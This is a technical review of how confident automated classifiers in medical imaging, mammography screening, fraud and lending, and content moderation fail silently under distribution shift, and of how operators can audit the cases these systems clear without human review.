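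AUROC averaged over the findings stayed almost the same when COVID-19 patients began to arrive. This is plausible, because a network can correctly report an opacity in the lung without knowing which disease caused it. But the average could hide a problem with one finding or one group of patients. In simulations of changes in the patient mix, scores for individual findings moved more than the averages did. Stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold still works, as the edema results from Stanford showed.

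The researchers compared groups of images from different periods using both the images' features and the classifier's outputs. This detected the arrival of COVID-19, but only after a delay. Its sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images. When they gradually increased the proportion of men, a test with 500 images per group never detected a significant change, while a test with 4,000 detected one after a 40% increase. A small hospital could need months to collect that many X-rays.

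Kore and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual labels, which reflects both calibration and how well a model separates cases. It was not much better than the other performance measures at revealing simulated changes. The study doesn't report the confidence of individual predictions for COVID-19 patients, so the number of their X-rays that the network classified as normal with high confidence is unknown. The earlier CT study did count poor outlines accepted on the basis of its scores, but its network had a different task, outlining lesions.

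### COVID-19 detectors that learned the wrong cues

Other researchers built new networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to identify the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. Their 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from publications and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from the US National Institutes of Health.

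The networks performed well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models generalised no better. The gap remained even when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it. They ran this check because a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs.

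Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 source raised the predicted odds of disease, and a marker typical of the other source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top of an image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

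In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the collections. They trained networks on the Spanish images, where both groups of patients came from the same region, and tested them on the original sources. Performance again dropped sharply. Even success at a new hospital would not prove that a network had learned to recognise the disease, because the networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either might be associated with COVID-19 in both places.

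These experiments show lower accuracy and much of the reason for it, but the results don't include calibration or the share of errors made with high confidence. Exchanging a marker does show that a medically irrelevant detail can raise the score. Unlike the models in the sepsis and admission studies, these networks were trained on COVID-19 images, and their problem came from how researchers had assembled the data, not from a disease missing from it.

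Models built for the new disease could also become outdated quickly. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* reports on a model trained to predict deaths among COVID-19 patients using blood samples taken up to October and tested on samples from November and December. It did significantly worse than the same approach did with a random split of all the samples. A random split puts patients from the same weeks in both the training and test data, so it overestimates performance in later months.

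### Shopping, lending and content moderation

Changes in consumer behaviour could cause similar problems. Suppose a bank's fraud model learned from 2019 data that a sudden move from local shops to unfamiliar online stores often means a stolen card. During a lockdown, many honest customers make the same change. The model confidently blocks their payments, but the bank soon learns of these errors because customers complain. The bank has less warning if a thief's purchases now resemble those of ordinary customers and the model confidently approves them.

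If a lender lets borrowers pause payments without recording them as late, a borrower who has lost a job may have the same clean record as one with a secure income. A credit model's confidence in repayment stays high because its data don't show the job loss. The lender may discover the errors only when the pause ends, possibly months later.

Automatic retraining doesn't necessarily help. Andonov and colleagues note that many models used in economics update at fixed intervals. An update in the middle of a lockdown could fit a sales or trading model to patterns that disappear when shops reopen, while a later update would leave the old model in use throughout the disruption.

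The pandemic also disrupted human review in content moderation. Large platforms, including YouTube and Facebook, sent many moderators home in March 2020 and relied more on automated decisions. This kind of change can increase errors even if the posts and the model's scores stay the same.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier flags 10,000 posts for possible removal. It is confident about 6,000 of them and removes them automatically, and 2% of those removals are mistakes. The other 4,000 go to moderators, who find that 1,400 break no rules. If the moderators are unavailable, the platform has two simple options:

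| | Moderators available | Remove all flagged posts | Leave uncertain posts online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts removed | 120 | 1,520 | 120 |
| Rule-breaking posts left online | 0 | 0 | 2,600 |

The example assumes that moderators make no mistakes. In all three cases, the classifier makes the same 120 confident errors. The additional errors come from uncertain predictions that moderators would normally have corrected. A rise in wrongful removals while reviewers are away therefore isn't evidence that the classifier has become overconfident. To establish that, the platform would have to separately check the posts it would have removed automatically before the change.

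## Deployed systems that act without review when confident

Operators of real services rarely publish figures like those in the moderation example. Errors among automated cases usually go unrecorded, and operators seldom release the confidence scores behind individual decisions. The best records come from medicine, where an earlier report or a later diagnosis can show that a system missed an abnormality in a case it confidently labelled "normal".

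### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Some vendors sell programs that write the reports for the chest X-rays they classify with the highest confidence. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports an X-ray only when it assigns very high confidence to there being no abnormality, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit estimates that this could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial program of this kind in Denmark. According to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, the program recognised 99.1% of abnormal films and 99.8% of critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the radiologists' own reports. The program could clear 28.0% of the normal films, or 7.8% of all films.

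The figures of 28.0% and 7.8% imply that about 72% of the patients had an abnormal film. Out of 1,000 films, the program would clear 78 normal ones and 6 or 7 abnormal ones, a selective risk of about 8%. In a check-up clinic where only 10% of films were abnormal, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would clear 252 normal films and about one abnormal film out of 1,000, a selective risk of 0.4%. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) reported that the study found a higher automation rate among outpatients, 11.6%.

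Most of the missed abnormalities were apparently minor. Plesner said the team could not find a film on which the program had made a major mistake, but a sensitivity of 99.8% for critical films implies that the program missed at least one.

A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), looked more closely at the severity of missed findings. The researchers collected films from 1,961 patients at four hospitals and adapted a commercial program to give each film a probability of being "remarkable". Two chest radiologists provided the correct labels, and one graded every missed finding as critical, clinically significant or insignificant. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three thresholds.

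| Remarkable films that the program missed | Unremarkable films that it cleared |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second nearly doubled the number of normal films cleared but produced ten times as many misses. Moving to the third doubled the misses and raised the share of normal films cleared by less than six percentage points. The researchers calculated these trade-offs on the test films themselves, so a hospital that set its threshold in advance might see different ones.

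Radiologists identified 87.2% of the remarkable films in their reports. When the researchers set the program to the same sensitivity, it made more critical misses than the radiologists did. Plesner attributed this to the patient's clinical background, which radiologists consider and the program doesn't. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough will look harder for pneumonia. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* nevertheless reports that the program made equal or fewer critical misses than radiologists. Both can be true because, at a strict threshold, the program misses so few remarkable films that its critical misses are few even if they make up a higher proportion of the total.

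The largest count comes from an audit of ChestLink in Birmingham, England, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The researchers compared the program's output with 82,761 reports that hospital staff had already written. ChestLink confidently reported 9,821 films as normal, about 12% of the total, which is below Oxipit's range. Clinicians had described an abnormality in 426 of those films (4.3%), and the researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

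The 15 cases were found only because someone had already read every film. Existing reports are also an imperfect standard, because if ChestLink and the clinician overlooked the same tumour, the audit counted that as agreement. The first Danish study suggests that reports miss many abnormalities. In some of the 426 disagreements, the clinician may have raised a false alarm. In Oxipit's interview *Dr. Aditya Kale*, Kale, one of the investigators, says the findings are good grounds for further work but that full deployment might be "a step too far at this point".

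According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania already uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, which lets healthy patients go home soon after the exam. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. If it used ChestLink for all of them and had Birmingham's rate of significant misses, it would have about 20 such misses a year. The real number is probably lower, because people at a check-up are healthier than hospital patients. But if no radiologist reads the cleared films, the clinic has no second report to compare them with and may learn of a miss only when the patient falls ill. A speaker at a debate that RSNA covered in 2026 pointed out that no legal framework assigns responsibility for findings that AI misses.

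### A rule with two thresholds for mammograms

Breast screening has better records, because national programmes document every scan and invite the same women back. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. About 6 in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists mostly read normal scans.

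Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a rule they call decision referral. Leibig had also led the 2017 study of referral for retinal photographs. A neural network gives each exam a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks, and the rule compares the score with two thresholds:

1. Below the lower threshold, the exam counts as normal.
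2. Above the upper threshold, it counts as suspicious. In practice this triggers a "safety net", a warning that appears only if the radiologist has called the exam normal.
3. Between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without seeing the network's assessment.

The researchers set both thresholds on validation data and then simulated the rule on past exams from two other screening sites, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. The simulation treated every confident prediction as final. The table shows the results for four values of the lower threshold, with the upper threshold fixed.

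| Cancers allowed below the lower threshold | Exams correctly classed as normal by the network | Sensitivity of the combined system | Specificity of the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 3% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 2% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 1% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. When the same network decided every case alone, it did worse on both measures, at 84.6% and 91.3%. At the 3% setting, the combined system did better than either. It missed 102 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with 128 for a radiologist. If the threshold carried over exactly to the new sites, about 30 of those 102 would be silent failures.

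The dataset included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It excluded cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so a tumour that both radiologists had missed could not count as an error by the network. The network therefore probably misses more than 3% of cancers. Vara, the company that developed the system, funded the study.

### What radiologists found behind the "normal" tag

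Vara's software then went into use in the German programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in the PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The company had calibrated the thresholds on past German exams so that about 60% would get a "normal" tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In the study, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

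Two radiologists still read every exam, including those the software had tagged as normal. The software scored every exam, but each radiologist chose whether to work in the viewer that displayed its predictions. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used that viewer. The table shows what happened to the exams tagged as normal.

| | AI group | Control group |
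|---|---|---|
| All women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Tagged normal, but recalled by radiologists | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers confirmed after a "normal" tag | 20 | 25 |
| Such cancers per 100,000 tagged exams | 13 | 23 |

Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 exams that the software had confidently called normal, about one in 5,800. Those 45 were 1.6% of all cancers found. A much larger study of past exams in Norway had a similar result. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 1.8% of the cancers found at screening were in the 70% of exams with the lowest scores.

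Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in tagged exams. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36, a difference at the edge of what chance could explain. They may have trusted the tag too much, since they spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged exam and 67 seconds on others. But they also recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged exams than the control group did, which is hard to reconcile with excessive trust. The groups also weren't random. Some radiologists read tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, and the researchers had to change their statistical analysis to correct for this.

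After that correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. The detection rate would still have been higher than in the control group, by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read.

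This comparison overstates the benefit of automation because it also counts the benefit of the safety net. In the AI group, radiologists changed 1,077 decisions after a safety-net warning, and 204 of those women had cancer. A screening programme could keep the warnings and still have radiologists read every exam. Compared with that programme, one that left exams tagged "normal" unread would have missed the 20 cancers in the AI group, or 1.2% of those found there. It would also have saved time and spared 1,885 healthy women a recall. About one in 95 of the recalls after a "normal" tag led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in that group.

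### Cancers found between screening rounds

The 45 cancers are a minimum. When the software and both radiologists call an exam normal, the woman does not get a biopsy, so no one knows whether they were right. If she has a tumour, it may grow until it causes symptoms and is diagnosed as an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines this as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled round. The diagnosis provides the missing label for a confident "normal", but only after a long delay. The PRAIM researchers planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

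Leaving these cancers out can make a system look much more accurate than it is. In the Norwegian study, the 10% of exams with the highest scores included 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. In Leibig and colleagues' data, the corresponding figures were 87.2% and 84.6%. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from counting cancers that nobody had found at screening. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, two of the six studies that reported error rates counted only cancers found at screening.

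An interval cancer doesn't always mean that the scan was misread, because some tumours start to grow after the scan or are invisible on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and 31% of the scans showed visible signs of cancer. In a smaller review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% as clear misses and 41% as correct negatives, while the rest showed only minimal signs. Counting interval cancers can also understate the number of missed cancers, because a slow-growing tumour may go unnoticed until the next round, when the programme records it as a cancer found by screening.

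Some interval cancers are unavoidable, but in a randomised trial they should be about equally common in both groups, so any real difference in the total comes from how the exams were read. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cases. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading.

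ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It does make a large increase unlikely. And it tested a more cautious rule than the one in the German simulation: a radiologist still read every low-risk scan, and high-risk scans had two readers. The result supports replacing two readers with one when the AI score is low. It can't show how many cancers that remaining reader caught after a low score, or how many more interval cancers there would have been without a reader.

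### A trial that left low-risk scans to the software

A Spanish trial called AITIC came closer to full automation. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) describes the trial, which included 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under the AI strategy, exams that the Transpara program classed as low risk counted as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading, and raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

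Every exam also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, which develops Transpara. This meant the women didn't depend on the software alone, and it let the researchers compare both strategies on the same scans. If the standard readers found a cancer in a low-risk exam, it counted against the AI strategy. The gain of one detected cancer per 1,000 women is a net figure, so the AI strategy could have missed some cancers that standard reading found while finding a larger number of others. Only follow-up could reveal tumours that both strategies missed.

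The breast studies differ mainly in who read a low-risk exam and how anyone could discover a missed cancer.

| Study | Human readers of a low-risk exam | How a cancer missed by the AI could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-referral simulation (Germany) | Two, before the AI scored the exam | The radiologists' original findings |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Two | The same two readers, or later follow-up |
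| MASAI (Sweden) | One | That reader, or an interval cancer |
| AITIC (Spain) | None under the AI strategy, two in parallel | The parallel reading, or later follow-up |

The trials therefore give good evidence that such systems can reduce human reading without lowering overall detection. There is much less evidence about services where nobody reads the low-risk scans, because each study kept human readers as a safeguard or a source of labels. A programme without those readers would lose both the safeguard and the labels.

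A screening programme would also have to check that its thresholds still work. When Google's system ran at 12 sites in England without influencing care, the researchers found a distribution shift in 9,266 new cases and had to recalibrate the threshold. Vara updated its AI models three times in about 20 months during the PRAIM study. A count of missed cancers from one period may therefore not hold after the software, scanners or thresholds change.

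### A breast-cancer post removed from Instagram

Appeals sometimes leave a detailed record of content moderation decisions, which have no equivalent of a screening registry. One example is *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a January 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Facebook (now Meta). In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram with eight photographs of breast-cancer symptoms, as part of a national awareness campaign. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier detected the post, and the system removed it without human review.

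Facebook's rules allowed nudity in images posted for breast-cancer awareness. The classifier was right that the photographs showed nudity, but whether the post broke the rules also depended on its text. The software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. A high nudity score was no evidence of whether the exception applied. Raising the threshold would not reliably have prevented the error, since a clearer photograph of a symptom would probably have scored even higher. The Oversight Board doesn't give the post's score or the threshold for automatic removal, so outsiders can't tell how confident the system was.

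Unlike a woman with an undetected tumour, the user knew of the error at once and appealed. But Facebook had less review capacity during the pandemic, and not every appeal reached a person. The company learned of its mistake only after the Oversight Board selected the case. It restored the post in December, after the October campaign had ended, and the Board called the harm irreversible.

The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when software has removed their posts, let them appeal to a human in certain cases, and improve its recognition of text in images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the company then introduced better detection of text about breast cancer on Instagram in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this contributed to the system sending human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed.

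The new text signal changed which posts the system could remove on its own, much as a novelty score can send a confident prediction to a reviewer. But it addresses one known exception and would not help with a different one that nobody had yet appealed. Reviewers may also have decided that some of the 2,500 posts did break the rules, so the number of corrected errors could be lower.

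## Finding errors by checking the cases the model was sure of

In most of the studies of deployed systems, a person also read the cases that the software cleared. In ordinary confidence-based routing, reviewers label only the referred cases, so the operator's records contain only the errors the model made with low confidence.

### Labels that depend on the decision

This is the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal treatment in machine learning to a 2017 paper led by Himabindu Lakkaraju. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether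 that person would have missed the court date.

Errors that no one reviews can greatly inflate a hospital's estimate of a model's sensitivity. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a tumour. The system confidently clears 8,000 X-rays, including 80 with a tumour, and sends the other 2,000 to a radiologist. The model had predicted "tumour" for 90 of the 120 tumours the radiologist finds. From the reviewed X-rays alone, the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 90/120, or 75%, but the true figure is 90/200, or 45%.

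Retraining has the same gap if developers use only reviewed cases, because the new training data then contain no corrected confident errors. If they also use the system's automatic decisions as labels, every confident error becomes a training example with the wrong answer.

Statistical corrections don't easily make up for the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to recover exact answers. Among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of getting a label must not depend on what the label is, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting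 one. A fixed confidence threshold breaks the second assumption, because cases above it have no chance of getting a label.

Unlike a judge, the operator can usually still get the missing answer, because the cleared film is in the archive and a radiologist can read it.

Some answers also arrive without a reviewer, as when a bank's customer reports a fraudulent payment, but they are useful only if someone has kept the prediction for comparison. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe a protocol called MedLog that records each prediction and can add the patient's outcome later. They used it in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, to follow a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Over 114 days and 212 patients, the records confirmed a staff complaint about frequent alarms just after admission, since 16.5% of all alarms came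 in the first hour.

The records also showed that predicted risk fell as a patient's latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could not have noticed or reported this fault, because a low score triggers no alarm.

### How many cases to check

When outcomes don't arrive by themselves, the operator can draw automated cases at random and have a person label them. If a share $p$ of the automated decisions is wrong, the chance that $n$ checks turn up at least one error is

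$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is 95%. So if 300 checks find no errors, the operator can be reasonably confident that selective risk is below about 1%. But 8,000 automated cases could still contain up to about 80 silent failures.

An operator can detect a large deterioration with far fewer checks. Suppose the operator checks 50 automated cases a week and raises an alarm at three or more errors. The table shows the chance of an alarm at different error rates, for this audit and a larger one.

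| True selective risk | Three or more errors in 50 checks | Six or more errors in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 19% | 56% |
| 5% | 46% | 94% |
| 12% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

In the opening example with 10,000 cases, an audit of 50 cases would very probably have revealed the rise from 1% to 12% in the first week. It would have missed a rise to 3% about four times in five.

If selective risk stays at 1%, a weekly audit of 50 cases has about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used for the same problem. The operator plots the error rate over time and sets limits that keep false alarms below a chosen rate while minimizing the delay before a true alarm.

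Auditors' mistakes can also inflate the reported error rate. If selective risk is 1% and auditors wrongly reject 2% of correct decisions, they will report an error rate of about 3%, and the smaller audit will raise a false alarm nearly one week in five. Having a second reader check every reported error would remove most of the wrong rejections.

An audit measures the problem but doesn't remove it. After the shift in the opening example, 50 checks would find about 6 of the 900 silent failures. The operator would then have to stop automating and recheck the earlier decisions.

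### Small groups need their own samples

A random sample of all automated cases contains few members of any small group. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of automated cases for most patients but in 30% for a group that makes up 2% of these cases. The overall selective risk is about 1.6%. An audit of 50 cases will include one patient from the group on average and raise an alarm less than 5% of the time. If the operator draws 20 cases from that group alone, the chance of finding three or more errors is 96%.

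To get an overall error rate from separate samples, the operator weights each group's error rate by its share of automated cases. Here that is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, which gives the same 1.6%.

A model's sensitivity can differ substantially between patient groups. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a network on retinal photographs from hospitals in California. It detected 66% of the eyes with diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral overall, but only 50% among Native American patients, compared with 79% among Indian patients.

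The lowest figure is itself based on too small a sample. The test set had 261 images of Native American patients, and the reported error rates imply that only about 45 of them showed the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. The 54% figure for White patients is based on 2,977 images and is much more reliable.

An operator can sample groups separately only if it knows which groups matter and records who belongs to them. For example, a hospital that doesn't record which patients have a chest drain can't draw a sample of sick patients without one.

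### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have an established way to check documents that software has set aside. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search a very large collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers don't read the low-ranked ones. A relevant document among those is the equivalent of a confident error that never reaches a human reviewer.

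In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed set, and describes "an odd fixation" in the profession on samples of 2,399. That number comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points:

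$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

The formula assumes the worst case, in which half the discarded documents are relevant. If the true share is 1%, a sample of this size has a margin of error of only about 0.4 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) therefore recommends reporting the sample size instead of a margin of error.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose lawyers find 10,000 relevant documents and discard 900,000 others, of which 1% are relevant. The discarded set then contains 9,000 relevant documents, and the search has found only 53% of the total. Similarly, when a disease is rare and a medical system clears many patients, the system can miss a large share of the cases even if its error rate among cleared patients is very low. An audit should therefore report both that error rate and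 the share of all cases the system missed.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reports that elusion tests are supplementing or replacing the older practice of measuring the software on a separate labelled set. A second ACEDS article, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that reviewers who know every document in the sample was originally judged irrelevant may be too ready to agree with that judgment. A hospital could avoid this bias by mixing cleared films into the ordinary queue without marking them.

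A random sample can find errors that no one suspects. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.*, the plaintiffs proposed a random sample of the discarded documents, while the defendants proposed to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The defendants' plan works only if someone already suspects what is missing, much as an appeals process depends on a user noticing the mistake.

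### Paying people to beat the classifier

Random checks take a lot of work when errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes classifiers that keep advertisements off offensive web pages. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer has to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and about 1,000 of the pages inspected will be harmless ones falsely labeled "hate speech".

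They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The design took several attempts:

1. At first, workers submitted web addresses and waited up to a few hours for trusted judges to check them. Workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.
2. The researchers then showed the classifier's answer at once. Workers submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some cheated by disputing correct answers.
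3. The final version had separate tasks for missed offensive pages and for false alarms. The reward for an error grew with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents.

For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. Sampling this way is standard practice because it includes more low-confidence pages, where errors are common.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the comparison sample | Errors among pages submitted by paid workers |
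|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |

Of the errors that workers found, 25% were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the comparison sample were close calls that a routing system would probably have referred to a human reviewer anyway.

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Workers saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so they could drop pages it got right, and the 27% excludes any they dropped. The advantage in confident errors is more convincing, because the comparison sample contained few of them.

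The errors the workers found also had patterns. A new model trained on some of these errors classified the others well, which would be unlikely if they were isolated oddities. It did poorly on errors from the comparison sample, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

### Searching groups of confident cases

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of cases to check. Their method needs only the inputs, the predictions and the confidence scores, so an operator could use it on a vendor's system without access to the model or its training data. It begins by dividing the confident cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then decides, one check at a time, which group to sample next by choosing the group with the highest value of

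$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far (an error earns 1, minus a small penalty for the reviewer's time), $n_i$ is the number of checks in that group, and $N$ is the number of checks in all groups. The second term raises the priority of groups that reviewers have rarely checked.

Suppose reviewers have made 20 checks across all groups, finding 4 errors in 10 checks of group A and 1 error in 5 checks of group B. Ignoring the time penalty, A scores 0.4 + 0.77 = 1.17 and B scores 0.2 + 1.09 = 1.29, so the next check goes to B despite its lower error rate. The full method also gives less weight to a group's old results as its unchecked cases run out.

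In one of four tests, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It learned to rely on colour and labelled white dogs as cats with high confidence. The method repeatedly sampled a group of brown dogs and a group of white chihuahuas, continuing with the chihuahuas until none were left. It soon moved on from a group of white cats, where the classifier was usually right.

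With checks limited to 20% of the confident cases, the full method did better than checking cases at random, checking the least confident ones, or checking those furthest from the training data. The last comparison is further evidence against using per-case novelty scores to find errors. The grouping accounted for part of the success, since errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same sizes.

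Lakkaraju and colleagues report regret, which is how far the total reward fell short of the best possible choice of groups, so the published results don't show how many errors a reviewer would find per hundred checks. Their confidence threshold was only 0.65, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 would have sent some of the errors in their tests to a reviewer. In three of the tests, the researchers caused confident errors themselves by removing certain kinds of training examples, which makes errors cluster. They acknowledge that if errors don't cluster, or if the recorded features don't distinguish the clusters, no such method can beat a blind search.

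*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two ideas. Software summarises the model's confident predictions as simple rules, and paid workers challenge those rules.

You can't estimate selective risk, the share of automatic decisions that are wrong, with either kind of search, because both deliberately look where errors are likely. An operator who finds 30 errors this way can fix them, but still needs a random sample of automatic decisions to tell whether 1% or 12% are wrong.

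### Watching the whole population

Checking cases takes reviewers' time, so operators also look for warning signs in unlabelled data. Koch had earlier described tests that compare whole groups of images, and the 2024 study measured how many images these tests need. The researchers used 130,486 retinal photographs to simulate clinics that saw only one kind of patient or image. The best test was a second network, trained on 1,000 images to tell old images from new ones. The table shows how often it detected the change, and the last two columns give the retinopathy network's results on the new mix.

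| Images in the new clinic | Detected with 50 test images | Detected with 500 test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | – | – | 94% | 66% |
| Only patients with other eye conditions | 97% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 47% | 100% | 92% | 66% |
| Only women | 4% | 4% | 94% | 66% |

How easily a change can be detected is a poor guide to its effect on patients. The test almost always detected the change at the clinic whose patients had other eye conditions, where the network was less accurate overall but found a larger share of the diseased eyes. The network performed equally well at the all-female clinic, but the test couldn't detect that change with 1,000 training images and needed 30,000 to detect it 79% of the time.

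Koch and colleagues state that detecting a shift isn't enough to monitor a device's performance, and that an alarm should start an investigation. Their tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a clinic that ran one every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Since an alarm doesn't show which predictions are wrong, the investigators would need labelled cases from the current period, which a random audit can supply.

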